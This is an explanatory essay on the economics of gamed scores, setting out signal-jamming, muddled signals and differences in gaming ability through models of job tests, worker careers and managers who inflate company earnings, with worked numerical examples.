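# When gaming a score destroys its information: signal-jamming, muddled signals and differences in the ability to game

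## Scores, gaming and what an observer can infer

Many decisions rest on a score that the person or organisation being judged can raise. Employers use test results, banks use credit scores, investors use company earnings, and universities use admissions tests. Applicants, borrowers, managers and students respond by preparing, tidying up their accounts or cheating. Economists have asked for about half a century what an observer can still learn from such scores. The best-known answer is Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. People usually shorten it to "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

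Gaming a score does not always destroy its information. In some models everyone inflates the score and observers lose nothing, while in others they lose a great deal. The loss depends largely on who inflates the score, by how much, and whether observers can tell.

### The terms, in one everyday case

Suppose a firm gives a reasoning test to all its job applicants. The firm is the *observer*, the party that draws conclusions, and the test result is the *score* (x). Each applicant also has a *natural score* (η), the result she would get if nothing depended on the test. The firm never sees the natural score. Frankel and Kartik (2019) call it the "natural action" in *Muddled Information*, because the score in their general model can be any action that others observe.

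*Gaming* is effort or trickery that raises the score without raising the natural score. It includes cheating, but also using practice papers or a paid tutor. An applicant who spends a month on practice papers is gaming the test in this sense, even if she learns something she will use in the job.

*Gaming ability* (γ, gamma) is how much a party inflates its score for a given reward. The word "ability" is slightly misleading, because the term covers motives and money as well as skill. For websites that want a high place in search results, Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, count the owner's skill at the work, his interest in it and the money he can spend on it. For online sellers who buy fake reviews, they count greed and a lack of scruples. In the job test, an applicant may have high gaming ability because she learns test formats quickly, because her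 parents pay for coaching, or because she is willing to look up the answers.

Her incentive to game the test depends on two more quantities. The *stakes* (s) are what she gains when the firm thinks better of her, and they are higher for a permanent job than for a week's temporary work. The *weight on the score* (β, beta) is how much the firm's estimate of her changes when her score rises by one point. If the firm ignores the test, β is zero and she has no reason to game it, however much she wants the job.

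We assume for now that the natural score is what the firm wants to know, which is a simplification. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) point out in *Stakes and Signals* that the people who do well on a no-stakes test may be the conscientious and the self-motivated as well as the able, so even a natural score reflects a mixture of traits.

### Four applicants

Ada and Ben have natural scores of 50, and Cleo and Dan have 60. The firm wants to tell the two pairs apart.

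If all four prepare and preparation adds 10 points to each result, Ada and Ben score 60, and Cleo and Dan score 70. Every score now differs from the natural score, but a firm that knows about the 10 points can subtract them and recover 50 and 60 exactly.

Now let only one person in each pair prepare. Ben adds 10 and Ada adds nothing; Dan adds 10 and Cleo adds nothing.

| Applicant | Natural score | Score if all four add 10 | Score if only Ben and Dan add 10 |
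|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Ben | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Cleo | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Dan | 60 | 70 | 70 |

The firm can still tell that a 50 comes from someone like Ada and a 70 from someone like Dan. But a 60 is equally likely to come from Ben, who inflated a 50, or from Cleo, who did not prepare, and the firm cannot tell them apart from the score. The firm therefore learns less than when all four prepared, even though total gaming is lower, at 20 points instead of 40.

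This example deliberately uses numbers that give two applicants the same score. If Ben and Dan added 7 points instead of 10, the four scores would be 50, 57, 60 and 67, and a firm that knew these were the only possibilities could work out each applicant's natural score. Real applicants have natural scores all along the scale and add different amounts, so nearly every score can come from several combinations of natural score and added points.

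### What the firm expects

The firm interprets a score based on what it thinks applicants do, and applicants act based on how they think the firm will interpret it. In an *equilibrium*, each side's behaviour is its best reply to the other's, and the firm's expectations about applicants are correct.

Frankel and Kartik describe one way to reach a stable rule, adapted here to the job test. A naive firm tries the test on people who have nothing to gain from it, estimates how scores relate to quality, and hires by that estimate. Applicants learn how the firm decides and start to push up their scores. The firm gathers new data and revises its rule, applicants adjust again, and this continues until a revision changes nothing. In an illustration from Frankel and Kartik, the naive rule puts a weight of 1 on the score and the process can settle at 0.7, where the data people generate in response to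 that weight support keeping it.

When all four prepare, the firm expects 10 points of inflation and subtracts them. Ada may dislike preparing, but if she skipped it, the firm would not know. She would score 50, the firm would subtract 10, and she would look like a 40. So she and the others all prepare, and none of them looks better than they are.

To have correct expectations, the firm has to be right about the pattern of preparation, but it doesn't need to know what any one applicant did. When only Ben and Dan prepare, the firm knows that preparation raises the average score by 5 points, and it might subtract 5 from every score. Its estimates would then be 45 for Ada, 55 for Ben and Cleo, and 65 for Dan. The average is right, but each estimate is off by 5 points. The firm would have been no less accurate if it had ignored the test and estimated 55 for all four.

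The firm can do better by treating a 50 as a 50, a 60 as a 55 and a 70 as a 60. Its estimate then rises by half a point for every point on the test, a weight of 0.5. Its estimates for Ada and Dan are now exactly right, while those for Ben and Cleo are still off by 5 points. When people game a score unevenly, a rational observer therefore corrects for the average inflation and moves its estimate less for each extra point.

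### Informativeness

*Informativeness* is how much the observer learns from the score. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the quantity the observer cares about that the score accounts for. R² is the square of the correlation between the score and that quantity, so it runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the observer can work out the quantity exactly from the score, while at 0 a linear estimate based on the score is no better than the group's average.

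We can compute R² for the four applicants. Without a test, the firm's best estimate is 55 for everyone, which is off by 5 points each time, so the average squared error is 25. If all four prepare, the firm subtracts 10 from each score and the error falls to zero, so R² is 1. If only Ben and Dan prepare, the firm's best estimates are off by 0, 5, 5 and 0 points, and the average squared error is 12.5. That is half the error without a test, so R² is 0.5.

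Scores can be inflated and still have an R² of 1. When all four prepare, every score is 10 points too high, but the firm still learns everything it wanted. R² always refers to a particular group and a particular quantity, so the same test can have a high R² for one purpose and a low one for another. Part of the argument over gaming is about which purpose counts.

### Three views, and where they part

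The first view is that gaming hides nothing when everyone expects it. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, makes this argument about company earnings, using a kind of model that Holmström had applied to the labour market in 1982. Managers inflate their earnings, but investors expect this and allow for it, so they are not misled. Economists call this hidden but expected inflation *signal-jamming*. It may still be costly, since Stein's managers sacrifice good investments to produce it.

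The second view is that differences in the ability to game a score *muddle* it. The score then reflects both quality and gaming ability, so an observer cannot determine either one from it. The accounting researchers Fischer and Verrecchia proposed this view for earnings reports in 2000, in a model that Nguyen (2015) summarises in *Reporting Bias*. Frankel and Kartik present it in general form.

The third view is that skill at gaming is evidence of quality, so an observer may learn more from a gamed score than from an ungamed one. Its main supporters are Reyes and colleagues, who studied a Brazilian school test that became a university admissions exam.

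Much of the disagreement comes down to whether gaming varies in a way that the observer cannot see. If Ben and Dan had enclosed their tutors' receipts with their applications, the firm would have taken 10 points off their scores and recovered all four natural scores. Stein's investors can make a similar correction because they know what managers want and can work out how much inflation will follow. In Fischer and Verrecchia's model the market does not observe the manager's objective, so, as Nguyen puts it, it cannot perfectly adjust for the bias. Frankel and Kartik state that their own model loses information because people respond unequally to incentives, not merely because test preparation exists. If everyone had the same gaming ability, the score in that model would reveal the natural score whatever weight the observer put on it.

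Exactly equal gaming must be rare outside a model. In practice, how much gaming muddles scores depends on how large the differences in gaming are relative to the differences in natural scores. If Ada and Ben have natural scores of 20, Cleo and Dan have natural scores of 90, and Ben and Dan each add 10 points as before, R² is 0.98 and the muddling is negligible. Muddling is worst among applicants with similar natural scores, and selective employers and universities mostly have to choose among such applicants.

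How gaming affects a score's information also depends on how the ability to game is related to the natural score. In the example with natural scores of 50 and 60, if only the stronger pair, Cleo and Dan, prepare, the scores are 50, 50, 70 and 70, and the firm can easily tell the pairs apart. If only the weaker pair prepare, all four score 60, and the firm can't tell them apart (an R² of 0). Either pattern can occur. Frankel and Kartik expect school preparation and access to test coaching to rise together, since family advantages help with both. They suspect the reverse for sellers who buy fake reviews, because less scrupulous sellers may also cut corners on the product.

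Gaming ability may also be correlated with what the observer ultimately wants to predict, which need not be the natural score. Suppose that Ben and Dan prepared because they are hard workers, and that hard work adds as much to job performance as it added to the test score. Then Ada will perform at 50, Ben and Cleo at 60, and Dan at 70, the same as their test scores. The firm was right to treat Ben and Cleo alike, and the natural scores would have accounted for only half of the variation in performance. This is the extreme case in favour of Reyes and colleagues' view. The four results are the same ones that looked unhelpful before, but the firm now wants to predict something different.

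Frankel and Kartik do not rule this out. Their 2021 paper allows for a college that values the ability to study for a test as well as aptitude, and their advice can reverse if the college cares enough about the ability to study. So they and Reyes and colleagues disagree less about the logic than about what gaming ability includes in a given setting, which is an empirical question.

The three views differ most clearly in their predictions about higher stakes. In Stein's account, managers who care more about today's share price inflate earnings more, but investors allow for the extra inflation and are not fooled. Frankel and Kartik conclude that as stakes rise, observers learn more about gaming ability and less about natural scores. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026) considers a related change, a more accurate test. It starts from the textbook result that a more precise signal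 always improves selection if nobody reacts to it. But when a test is more accurate, applicants can be more confident that looking qualified will win approval, so they put more effort into looking qualified, which works against the gain in accuracy.

Reyes and colleagues report that exam scores in Brazil predicted students' college results better after the exam began to decide admissions, which is the opposite of muddling. They do not claim that this must happen everywhere. They write that gaming ability may be knowledge of the selection procedure or a talent for manipulation unrelated to productivity, but that it may also reflect work ethic or interest in the position.

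## The first view: gaming that everyone expects hides nothing

This view rests mainly on two models, Bengt Holmström's of workers who want to look talented and Stein's of managers who want their company to look profitable. The term signal-jamming comes from a different setting. *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) models an established company that attacks a new rival. The rival is unsure how profitable it will be and uses its current profits to decide whether to stay in the market, so the established company attacks to spoil that evidence. The rival already knows what sort of company it faces, so the attack isn't meant to prove anything about the attacker.

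### A worker whose talent nobody knows

Hermalin and Weisbach (2017) recall in *Assessing Managerial Ability* that Holmström's paper first appeared in a hard-to-find volume in honour of Lars Wahlbeck, and that students treasured their photocopies until the *Review of Economic Studies* reprinted it in 1999. The paper responded to Eugene Fama, who had argued in 1980 that the job market alone gives managers a reason to perform, because a manager who looks able can command higher pay. Holmström modelled the argument to see how far it held.

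In the model, a worker's output in any year is the sum of her talent, her effort and her luck:

x = θ + a + ε

Everyone can see output, x. Only the worker sees her effort, a, and nobody, including her, sees her talent, θ (theta), or her luck, ε (epsilon). She and the employers begin with the same rough idea of her talent, a bell curve around some average. Employers compete for her, so each year they pay her in advance what they expect her to produce, rather than paying by results. If they instead paid her the full value of her actual output, she would have no reason to care what anyone thought of her talent.

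Her natural score here is θ + ε, the output she would produce if she had nobody to impress. Effort corresponds to gaming. Although effort in this model produces something useful, it poses the same problem for an employer trying to measure talent as practice papers did for the firm.

Employers deal with it by asking how much effort a worker in her position would choose. They subtract that amount from her output, and if they are right they are left with θ + ε. They then combine this figure with what they already believed about her, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. The weight on the new figure is

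β = (variance of talent) / (variance of talent + variance of luck)

If talent varies as much between workers as luck varies from year to year, β is 0.5, and employers move their estimate halfway towards what they have just seen.

The worker can do the same reasoning. Employers settle how much to subtract without seeing what she actually did, so one more unit of effort raises their estimate of her talent by β, and her wage next year rises by the same amount. She has to wait a year for it. If δ (delta) is the value today of one unit of pay next year, the extra effort is worth δβ to her now. In a career of two years she therefore adds effort until one more unit would cost her exactly that:

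g′(a) = δβ

where g(a) is the cost of effort to her and g′(a) is the cost of one unit more.

Suppose δ is 0.9 and effort a costs her a²/2, so its marginal cost is a. Her effort in the first year is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The efficient amount is 1, where the marginal cost equals the one unit of output that each unit of effort adds. In the second year she makes no effort, because she has no third employer to impress.

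Suppose that the average worker has a talent of 10, and that one worker's talent and luck in the first year add up to 12. Her effort adds 0.45, so she produces 12.45. Employers subtract 0.45 to get 12, then estimate her talent at 11, halfway between 10 and 12. If nobody made any effort, she would produce 12 and employers would also estimate her talent at 11. R² for talent is 0.5 in both cases, and the missing half is due to luck.

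Like Ada in the job test, she cannot profit by quietly giving up. If she made no effort, her output would be 12, employers would still subtract 0.45, and their estimate would drop to about 10.78. Her next wage would be 0.225 lower, a loss worth about 0.20 today, and she would save only 0.10 in effort costs. Hermalin and Weisbach compare her to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as possible just to stay where she is.

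In this simple version, the result holds even if the worker knows her own talent. An extra unit of effort would still raise her next wage by β and be just as burdensome, so talented and untalented workers would all choose 0.45 and employers could still subtract it. Private knowledge causes trouble when it changes how much people game.

These figures differ from those given by the formula in the 1999 text. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, points out that Holmström's formula for effort adds up the gains from the current year onwards, although the worker has already received this year's wage when she chooses her effort. In the two-year example, the extra term adds 1 to first-year effort, bringing it to 1.45, well above the efficient level. Starting the sum a year later gives 0.45. Heinsalu also corrects a related formula and a step in a proof, and concludes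 that Holmström's results are qualitatively unchanged.

### Why effort fades over a career

In a career longer than two years, a worker who looks talented early on benefits for longer, so she works harder at the start. Hermalin and Weisbach calculate the return on effort for a ten-year career, keeping the discount factor the same and the variances equal. In the first year it is about 1.35, so a worker with the costs above would make more than the efficient effort of 1. The same formula gives 0.49 in the fifth year, 0.09 in the ninth and zero in the tenth.

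Effort falls partly because she has fewer years left to enjoy a good reputation, and partly because employers know her better. Her first year's output moves their estimate by half of the surprise, the second year's by a third and the ninth year's by a tenth, so she gains less and less from a good year.

These changes in effort don't affect how fast employers learn about talent. After nine years they can account for 90% of the variation in talent, just as they would if every worker had coasted from the beginning. They only need to subtract the effort they expect, which is 1.35 in the first year and 0.09 in the ninth.

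Holmström also considered talent that drifts over time, so that old results go stale and employers never finish learning. The worker then has a lasting reason to make an effort. If β is the weight that employers settle on, her steady effort satisfies

g′(a) = δβ / (1 − δ(1 − β))

a formula that Heinsalu's corrections leave standing. With δ at 0.9 and β at 0.5, effort settles at about 0.82, closer to the efficient 1 than in the two-year case but still below it.

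Direct evidence on this is hard to get because it requires data on both individual output and careers. Hermalin and Weisbach report that studies of how executives' pay changes over their careers generally fit the theory, and that investors in private equity and hedge funds move their money after good and bad results much as the learning formulas predict. These findings support the idea that observers learn sensibly from results, but they are weaker support for the claim that matters here, that observers subtract the right amount of gaming.

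### Managers who borrow from next year

Stein applied the method to company earnings. A company's natural earnings have a permanent part, whose small yearly changes last, and a transitory part, which affects only one year. Neither managers nor investors can see the two parts separately, so investors have to guess from the total how much of a good year will last.

Managers can raise this year's earnings by borrowing from next year's. They need no bank for this. They can sell an asset before it is ripe, or skip spending that would have paid off later. Stein's examples include extra staff time for clients and low prices to win market share. Accountants do not record either one as an investment, so outsiders cannot distinguish a cut in them from ordinary good business. If managers borrow b this year, next year's earnings fall by c(b). Reported earnings are therefore

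reported earnings = natural earnings + b (this year) − c(b) (for last year's borrowing)

Managers who borrow first give up the projects that would only just have earned r, the return that shareholders require, so the first pound borrowed costs them 1 + r pounds next year. To borrow more, they have to give up better and better projects, so the cost of one more pound, c′(b), keeps rising.

In Stein's model, a manager who owns shares collects this year's earnings as a dividend, sells a fraction π of her shares at the market price and keeps the rest. The fraction π represents the stakes, and it can also stand for the chance of a takeover that would force her to sell, or for the company's need to raise money by issuing shares.

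One more pound of borrowing gives her a pound more in earnings now. It also raises the share price. Investors take the pound partly for a lasting improvement and raise their forecast for every future year by α₀, the weight they put on current earnings. An extra α₀ a year for ever is worth α₀/r today, and she sells a fraction π of her shares, so this is worth πα₀/r to her. Next year the company earns c′(b) less, and she bears that loss only on the shares she has kept, with a year's discount. She stops borrowing when the gain equals the loss:

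1 + πα₀/r = (1 − π) c′(b) / (1 + r)

Solving for the cost of the last pound borrowed gives Stein's result:

c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] × [1 + πα₀/r]

The first bracket is larger than 1 + r because she sells some shares before the cost comes due. The second bracket reflects the gain on the share price. If she never sells, π is zero and the formula reduces to c′(b) = 1 + r, so she gives up no project worth keeping. Subtracting 1 from c′(b) gives the hurdle rate, which is the return a project must offer for her to keep it.

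The weight α₀ depends on how much of the variation in earnings tends to last. Stein uses Holmström's formula, α₀ = √(k²/4 + k) − k/2, where k is the variance of the permanent shocks divided by that of the transitory ones. When permanent shocks have half the variance of transitory ones, α₀ is 0.5.

Suppose shareholders require a 10% return, α₀ is 0.5, and the manager sells 5% of her shares each year. The first bracket is 1.1/0.95 ≈ 1.158, and the second is 1 + 0.05 × 0.5/0.1 = 1.25. Their product is about 1.447, so she demands a return of about 45% from projects that should only have to earn 10%. The table shows how this hurdle varies when shareholders require 10%.

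| Share of holding sold each year (π) | Weight on current earnings (α₀) | Return managers demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 22% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 83% |

These effects are large for such small sales of shares because the company's value rises by £5 for every extra pound of reported earnings when α₀ is 0.5 and r is 10%. If investors respond less than that, managers have less to gain and the hurdle is lower.

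### How investors get the true figure back

Suppose that the cost of borrowing rises steadily with the amount borrowed, and that the manager with the 45% hurdle ends up borrowing £10 million every year. The projects she gives up would have earned between 10% and 45%, or about 27% on average, so she repays about £12.7 million every year. If natural earnings are £100 million, the company reports 100 + 10 − 12.7, or about £97.3 million. That is about £2.7 million less than it would have reported honestly, even though it inflates its earnings every year.

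Investors who understand her incentives can work out both amounts. They add £2.7 million to the company's reported earnings to get its exact natural earnings, in good years and bad. They still have to guess how much of a good year will last, but they would have to do that without the gaming too.

Even so, she has to keep borrowing. If she stopped for a year, the company would report £87.3 million. Investors would add their usual £2.7 million and conclude that natural earnings had fallen to £90 million. They would cut their forecast by £5 million for every future year, and the company would lose £50 million in value.

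Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties end up worse off because neither can rely on the other. Everyone would prefer a world in which managers did not borrow and investors took reported earnings at face value. But in that world a manager could add £50 million to the company's value by secretly borrowing £10 million, so she would do it, and investors would stop trusting the figures.

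The finance economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that short-sighted management is a problem only when managers care too little about their share price or misunderstand what drives it. He reasoned that an efficient market would see through inflated earnings, so managers would gain nothing by inflating them. Stein agrees that the market sees through inflated earnings, but argues that managers inflate them anyway because the market marks down anyone who stops. The more managers care about the share price, the more they inflate.

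Jensen also cited a 1985 finding by McConnell and Muscarella that share prices outside the oil industry tend to rise when companies announce more investment. He took this to mean that managers had no reason to hold investment back. Stein replies that prices should rise in this way if managers *do* hold back. When a manager who demands 45% announces a project, investors can infer that she expects at least 45% from it, which is much better news than a project that has only cleared 10%. Jensen's other evidence was young technology companies with high share prices and no profits. Stein treats these as cases where α₀ is low, since investors can learn little about the future of a company with no finished product from its current earnings, and managers have little to gain by inflating them.

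All this makes the model hard to refute, as Stein more or less admits. Managers are most likely to sacrifice spending that accounts do not show, so researchers can't learn much about it from ordinary accounting data. Stein's one example is Analog Devices, a semiconductor company that set up an arm in 1980 to finance small technology firms. Accounting rules kept those firms' profits and losses out of Analog's earnings until 1985, when the rules changed and Analog had to deduct the losses. It invested $9.7 million in such firms in 1984, but only $4.5 million in 1986 and $6.1 million in 1987, while its spending on in-house research kept growing. Stein calls the case suggestive and wants a wider study. The case also fits his model imperfectly, because Analog reported the new expense on a separate line, where investors could have seen it and allowed for it.

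### When managers know whether the bad news will last

In Stein's model, managers know no more about the company's future than investors do. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2022; revised June 2026) changes that assumption. In its model, a shock lowers a company's value, and only the manager knows how lasting the damage is. She then decides how much to invest. Investors see only earnings after investment, with some noise added.

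Every manager cuts investment to make earnings look better. Managers whose companies have only temporary damage cut it further below the level they would otherwise have chosen. Their companies tend to have higher earnings already, so a strong report is convincing evidence that the damage is temporary. Skipping a year of research also does less harm to a healthy company than to one that needs new products to survive. Higher reported earnings therefore make investors more confident that the trouble will pass. Investors can't work out exactly what the manager knows, whereas in Stein's model they could work out natural earnings exactly, but they still learn something from the gaming. This is similar to the job test in which only the stronger applicants prepare.

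Aghamolla and colleagues tested this using an American scandal. From September 2003, regulators investigated 25 families of mutual funds for illegal trading. Savers withdrew their money and the funds had to sell shares, which put pressure on the share prices of companies they held for reasons unrelated to how those companies were run. In 11.2% of the 81,574 company-quarters studied between 2000 and 2006, the company cut research spending and either met analysts' forecasts or beat them by no more than a cent a share. This was 24.9 percentage points more likely at companies whose exposure to the tainted funds was at or above the median for exposed companies.

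Investors seem to have approved. Among the more exposed companies, those that hit the target while cutting research had three-day announcement returns 0.9% higher, after adjusting for the earnings surprise. If every company inflated its earnings in the way Stein describes, the surprise should have accounted for the whole reaction. Shares in the companies that cut research and hit the target also did better over the following two years than those of matched companies that missed their forecasts.

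This result calls for caution because the comparison companies had all missed their forecasts, and companies that miss may be worse in ways that the matching did not catch. Tainted funds also held an average of only 0.1% of a company's shares across the whole sample, which is a small holding to have such a large effect, although the researchers point out that the average holding equaled about five days of trading in the shares.

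*Do Capital Markets Punish Managerial Myopia*, by contrast, finds that share prices fall when managers cut research to reach a short-term earnings goal, and that the penalty is larger where investors are more sophisticated. The two findings could both be true, since a cut by a company caught up in someone else's scandal may mean something different from a cut in an ordinary quarter. But neither fits Stein's model exactly, because investors could apparently see enough of the cuts to react, whereas in the model they never see them.

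### What observers have to know

In Stein's model, investors need to know each manager's reasons for inflating earnings, and these reasons can differ. Stein cites a survey of about 500 American and Japanese companies, in which American executives ranked a rising share price second out of nine objectives and Japanese executives ranked it last. An investor who knows this can correct an American company's reported earnings by a large amount and a Japanese company's by a small amount, and judge both correctly.

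Investors cannot correct accurately for gaming when they can't see how managers differ. Suppose two managers have the same costs of borrowing as before, but one sells 5% of her shares each year and the other sells 1%. The second borrows only about £1.9 million a year, so investors should add back about £0.3 million to her reported earnings, instead of the £2.7 million they should add back for the first. If a company reports £97.3 million and investors do not know which manager runs it, its natural earnings could be £100 million or £97.5 million. At 10% a year, that changes the company's value by about £25 million.

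People with the same reasons to game may respond differently. Suppose that half of Holmström's workers find effort twice as easy as the others do, and that employers cannot tell which ones. These workers make twice the effort, so any single correction is too large for some workers and too small for others. If the variances of talent and luck are both 1, R² falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. If these workers instead find effort ten times as easy, R² falls to about 0.29.

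Observers also have to weigh new information correctly. Hermalin and Weisbach review psychological research finding that people tend to give too much weight to new information and too little to what they already knew. If employers moved their estimate by 0.7 of each surprise instead of 0.5, the worker in the two-year example would exert effort of 0.63. Employers who had learned to expect 0.63 could still subtract it. Their estimates of talent would be worse, but only because they overreacted to luck.

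### Scores with a ceiling

Holmström's workers can always produce a little more, and Stein's companies can always report higher earnings. But many scores have a maximum. On a test out of 100, gaming can destroy information even if everyone has the same reason to game and is equally good at it, and the observer knows this.

In a hypothetical example, four applicants have natural scores of 75, 85, 92 and 98, and preparation adds the same number of points to each, with scores capped at 100.

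| Points added for everyone | Scores | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75, 85, 92, 98 | 1 |
| 10 | 85, 95, 100, 100 | 0.94 |
| 15 | 90, 100, 100, 100 | 0.71 |
| 25 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 |

With 10 points of preparation, the firm can subtract 10 from the two lower scores and recover 75 and 85. It can't do this for the other two applicants, because both score 100. The R² is still 0.94, but a firm that wants to hire the single best applicant can't tell which of the top two is better. With 25 points of preparation, the firm learns nothing from the scores.

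In the table, applicants add points mechanically. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, shows that the same crowding arises when people choose how much to exaggerate. In his model, an informed person makes a claim about herself to someone who can't check it. She always wants to seem better than she is, and her cost of lying rises faster and faster with the size of the lie. Everyone has the same wish and the same costs.

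Small lies carry almost no penalty in such a model, so almost everyone claims somewhat more than the truth. The listener expects this and can still work out the truth, provided that each person claims more than the person just below her. This fails near the top of the scale, because people of middling quality already make the claims that honest high-quality people would have made, and the best cannot claim anything higher. In the equilibria that *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* concentrates on, people at the lower end reveal their quality through their inflated claims, while those at the upper end form one or more groups whose members the listener cannot tell apart. How much information survives depends on how heavily lying is penalised, but some people share the highest claims however heavy the penalty.

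The argument that gaming is harmless is weakest for scores where many people are close to the maximum, such as an easy exam or a five-star rating. An examiner can recover much of the lost information by adding harder questions, even if every candidate prepares as much as before.

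## The second view in company accounts: investors who do not know what the manager wants

The managers in Stein's model mislead nobody, so they would be better off if they could not inflate earnings. Jiang (2023) notes in the lecture slides *Costly Misreporting and Earnings Management* that this does not seem to fit the empirical findings. Fischer and Verrecchia had offered a simple way around the problem in 2000. In their model, investors are unsure about both the company's earnings and how much the manager wants a higher price.

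Investors may well be unsure what the manager wants. Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues, in *How uncertain is the market about managers’ reporting objectives?*, mention her pay, her time horizon, her tolerance for lawsuits and how much misreporting troubles her conscience. She may even want a lower share price. If the company is about to grant her options, a low price on the grant date lets her buy the shares cheaply later.

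### From the manager's choice to the weight on earnings

Fischer and Verrecchia write r for reported earnings, e for the earnings the manager sees and x for her gain from a higher price. Reported earnings are a score, so we keep x for them, and the earnings she sees are a natural score, so we keep η for those. We call her gain z. The other letters below are Fischer and Verrecchia's.

A company is worth v. Investors expect v to be zero before the report, which only means that we measure everything as a surprise. The manager sees

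η = v + n

where n is accounting error, and she reports x = η + b, where b is the bias she adds. The bias costs her cb²/2, so each extra pound of it costs more than the last. The cost stands for the time she spends looking for leeway in the accounting rules, arguments with the auditor and the risk of legal trouble. In return she gains z for every pound on the company's market price, P, and she chooses the bias that makes zP − cb²/2 as large as possible. Investors do not see z. They know only that it follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ_z.

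Suppose investors price the company by a straight-line rule, P = α + βx. One more pound of bias raises the price by β, which is worth zβ to the manager, and costs her cb. She stops where the two are equal:

b = zβ/c

The bias does not depend on η, so managers with the same z and c add the same amount whether their earnings are excellent or dreadful. The ratio z/c is gaming ability, because it determines how much a manager inflates her report for a given weight on the score. Results are similar whether managers differ in what they want or in their cost of misreporting, as a 2004 model by Dye and Sridhar shows for the case where investors do not know the cost.

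Investors therefore see x = v + n + zβ/c. Since v, n and z are unrelated, the variance of the report is the sum of their three contributions. Only the first tells investors about the company's value, and the best weight is its share of the total:

β = σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_n² + β²σ_z²/c²)

The weight appears on both sides of the equation because investors and managers react to each other. A larger weight makes inflation more rewarding, which widens the gap in inflation between managers with a high z and those with a low z. This makes the report noisier, so investors should give it less weight.

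Multiplying out gives a cubic equation, β³σ_z² + β(σ_v² + σ_n²)c² − σ_v²c² = 0. Its left side is negative when β is zero and increases with β, so the equation has only one real solution. Investors also subtract the average bias, μβ/c, before they apply the weight, so the constant in their rule is α = −β²μ/c. Nguyen shows that the price leaves a share 1 − β of the variation in v unexplained, so in this model R² equals β, the weight on the score.

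### One report, three different companies

In this example, money is in millions of pounds, the company's value has a variance of 1, there is no accounting error, c is 1 and the average z is 3.

If investors know that z is 3, the equation gives β = 1. The manager adds £3 million, investors subtract £3 million, and they learn the company's value exactly, as in Stein's model.

If z varies between managers with a standard deviation of 2, the right weight satisfies β = 1/(1 + 4β²). If investors gave the report a weight of 1, the bias would have a variance of 4 and the report a variance of 5, so the right weight would be 0.2. But if they gave it 0.2, managers would inflate it very little, and the right weight would be 0.86. At 0.5 the bias has a variance of 1, the same as the company's value, so 0.5 is the right weight and half the information is lost.

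The average bias is now £1.5 million. Investors subtract it and halve what remains, so the price is 0.5x − 0.75. Here are three companies that investors cannot tell apart:

| True value (£m) | Manager's z | Bias (£m) | Reported earnings (£m) | Price (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| −1 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Investors are right on average about companies that report £1.5 million, and they can't do better with the report alone.

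### What the model predicts

The next table keeps everything in the example the same except how much z varies.

| Standard deviation of z | Weight on earnings (and R²) | Average bias (£m) | Amount investors take off the price (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 2.05 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 1.03 | 0.36 |

As investors become less sure what managers want, they rely less on earnings and discount the price less for expected bias. Managers also inflate earnings less, because doing so raises the price less. They inflate most in the top row of the table, where investors lose no information. *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) describes the reverse case, in which investors learn more about managers' incentives, prices respond more to reports, and bias increases.

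Investors also give the report less weight when misreporting is easier. If c falls from 1 to 0.5 and the standard deviation of z stays at 2, β drops from 0.50 to 0.34, although the average bias rises to about £2.07 million. The amount investors take off the price falls only from £0.75 million to £0.71 million, because the larger bias is nearly offset by the lower weight on the report. In this example the price correction is largest when c is 1, because investors mostly ignore the report when c is very low and have little bias to correct when c is very high.

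The weight is higher when investors know less about the company to begin with, and lower when the accounts contain more honest error. Gaming lowers the weight by less when the accounts already contain error, because investors who distrust the figures give managers less reason to inflate them. If accounting error has a variance of 1, the weight would be 0.5 without gaming and is about 0.39 with it, a drop of 0.11, compared with a drop of 0.5 when the accounts are free of error. *Imperfect Accounting and Reporting Bias* extends the model by adding that errors also make it harder for outsiders to work out the correct figures and detect fraud, so they may make misreporting less risky as well as less rewarding.

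### Why a manager might defend her discretion

Stein's managers would gladly give up the power to inflate earnings. In Fischer and Verrecchia's model some managers would fight to keep it. Compared with a world in which everybody knows that she has to report η, discretion is worth on average

β²(σ_z² − μ²) / (2c)

to a manager who does not yet know her own z. It is positive when her wishes vary a lot and lean only slightly towards a higher price. Investors then take little off the price, and she can push it in whichever direction suits her when the time comes. Such managers have a reason to lobby against stricter accounting rules.

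In the example with a mean z of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the formula gives −0.625, so the average manager would rather have no discretion. With a mean of 1 it gives +0.375. Even with a mean of 3, the roughly 13% of managers whose z is above 6 or below 0 still gain. A manager with a z of 7 adds £3.5 million of bias, which raises the price by £1.75 million. Investors take off £0.75 million, and the remaining £1 million is worth 7 to her, while the bias costs her about 6.1. Prices are right on average, but the managers with the most unusual motives gain at the expense of the others.

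### Reports that employers read too

*Deceiving Two Masters* (Feller and Schafer, 2024) models a report that investors read and that Holmström's employers also use to judge the manager's talent. An earlier draft (2019) sets out the model in detail and cites a survey of 169 finance chiefs, 80.4% of whom believed that senior managers misrepresent earnings to avoid damage to their careers. Outsiders can see a manager's age, but not her career plans, her patience or, in many cases, the pension and deferred pay she would lose by leaving.

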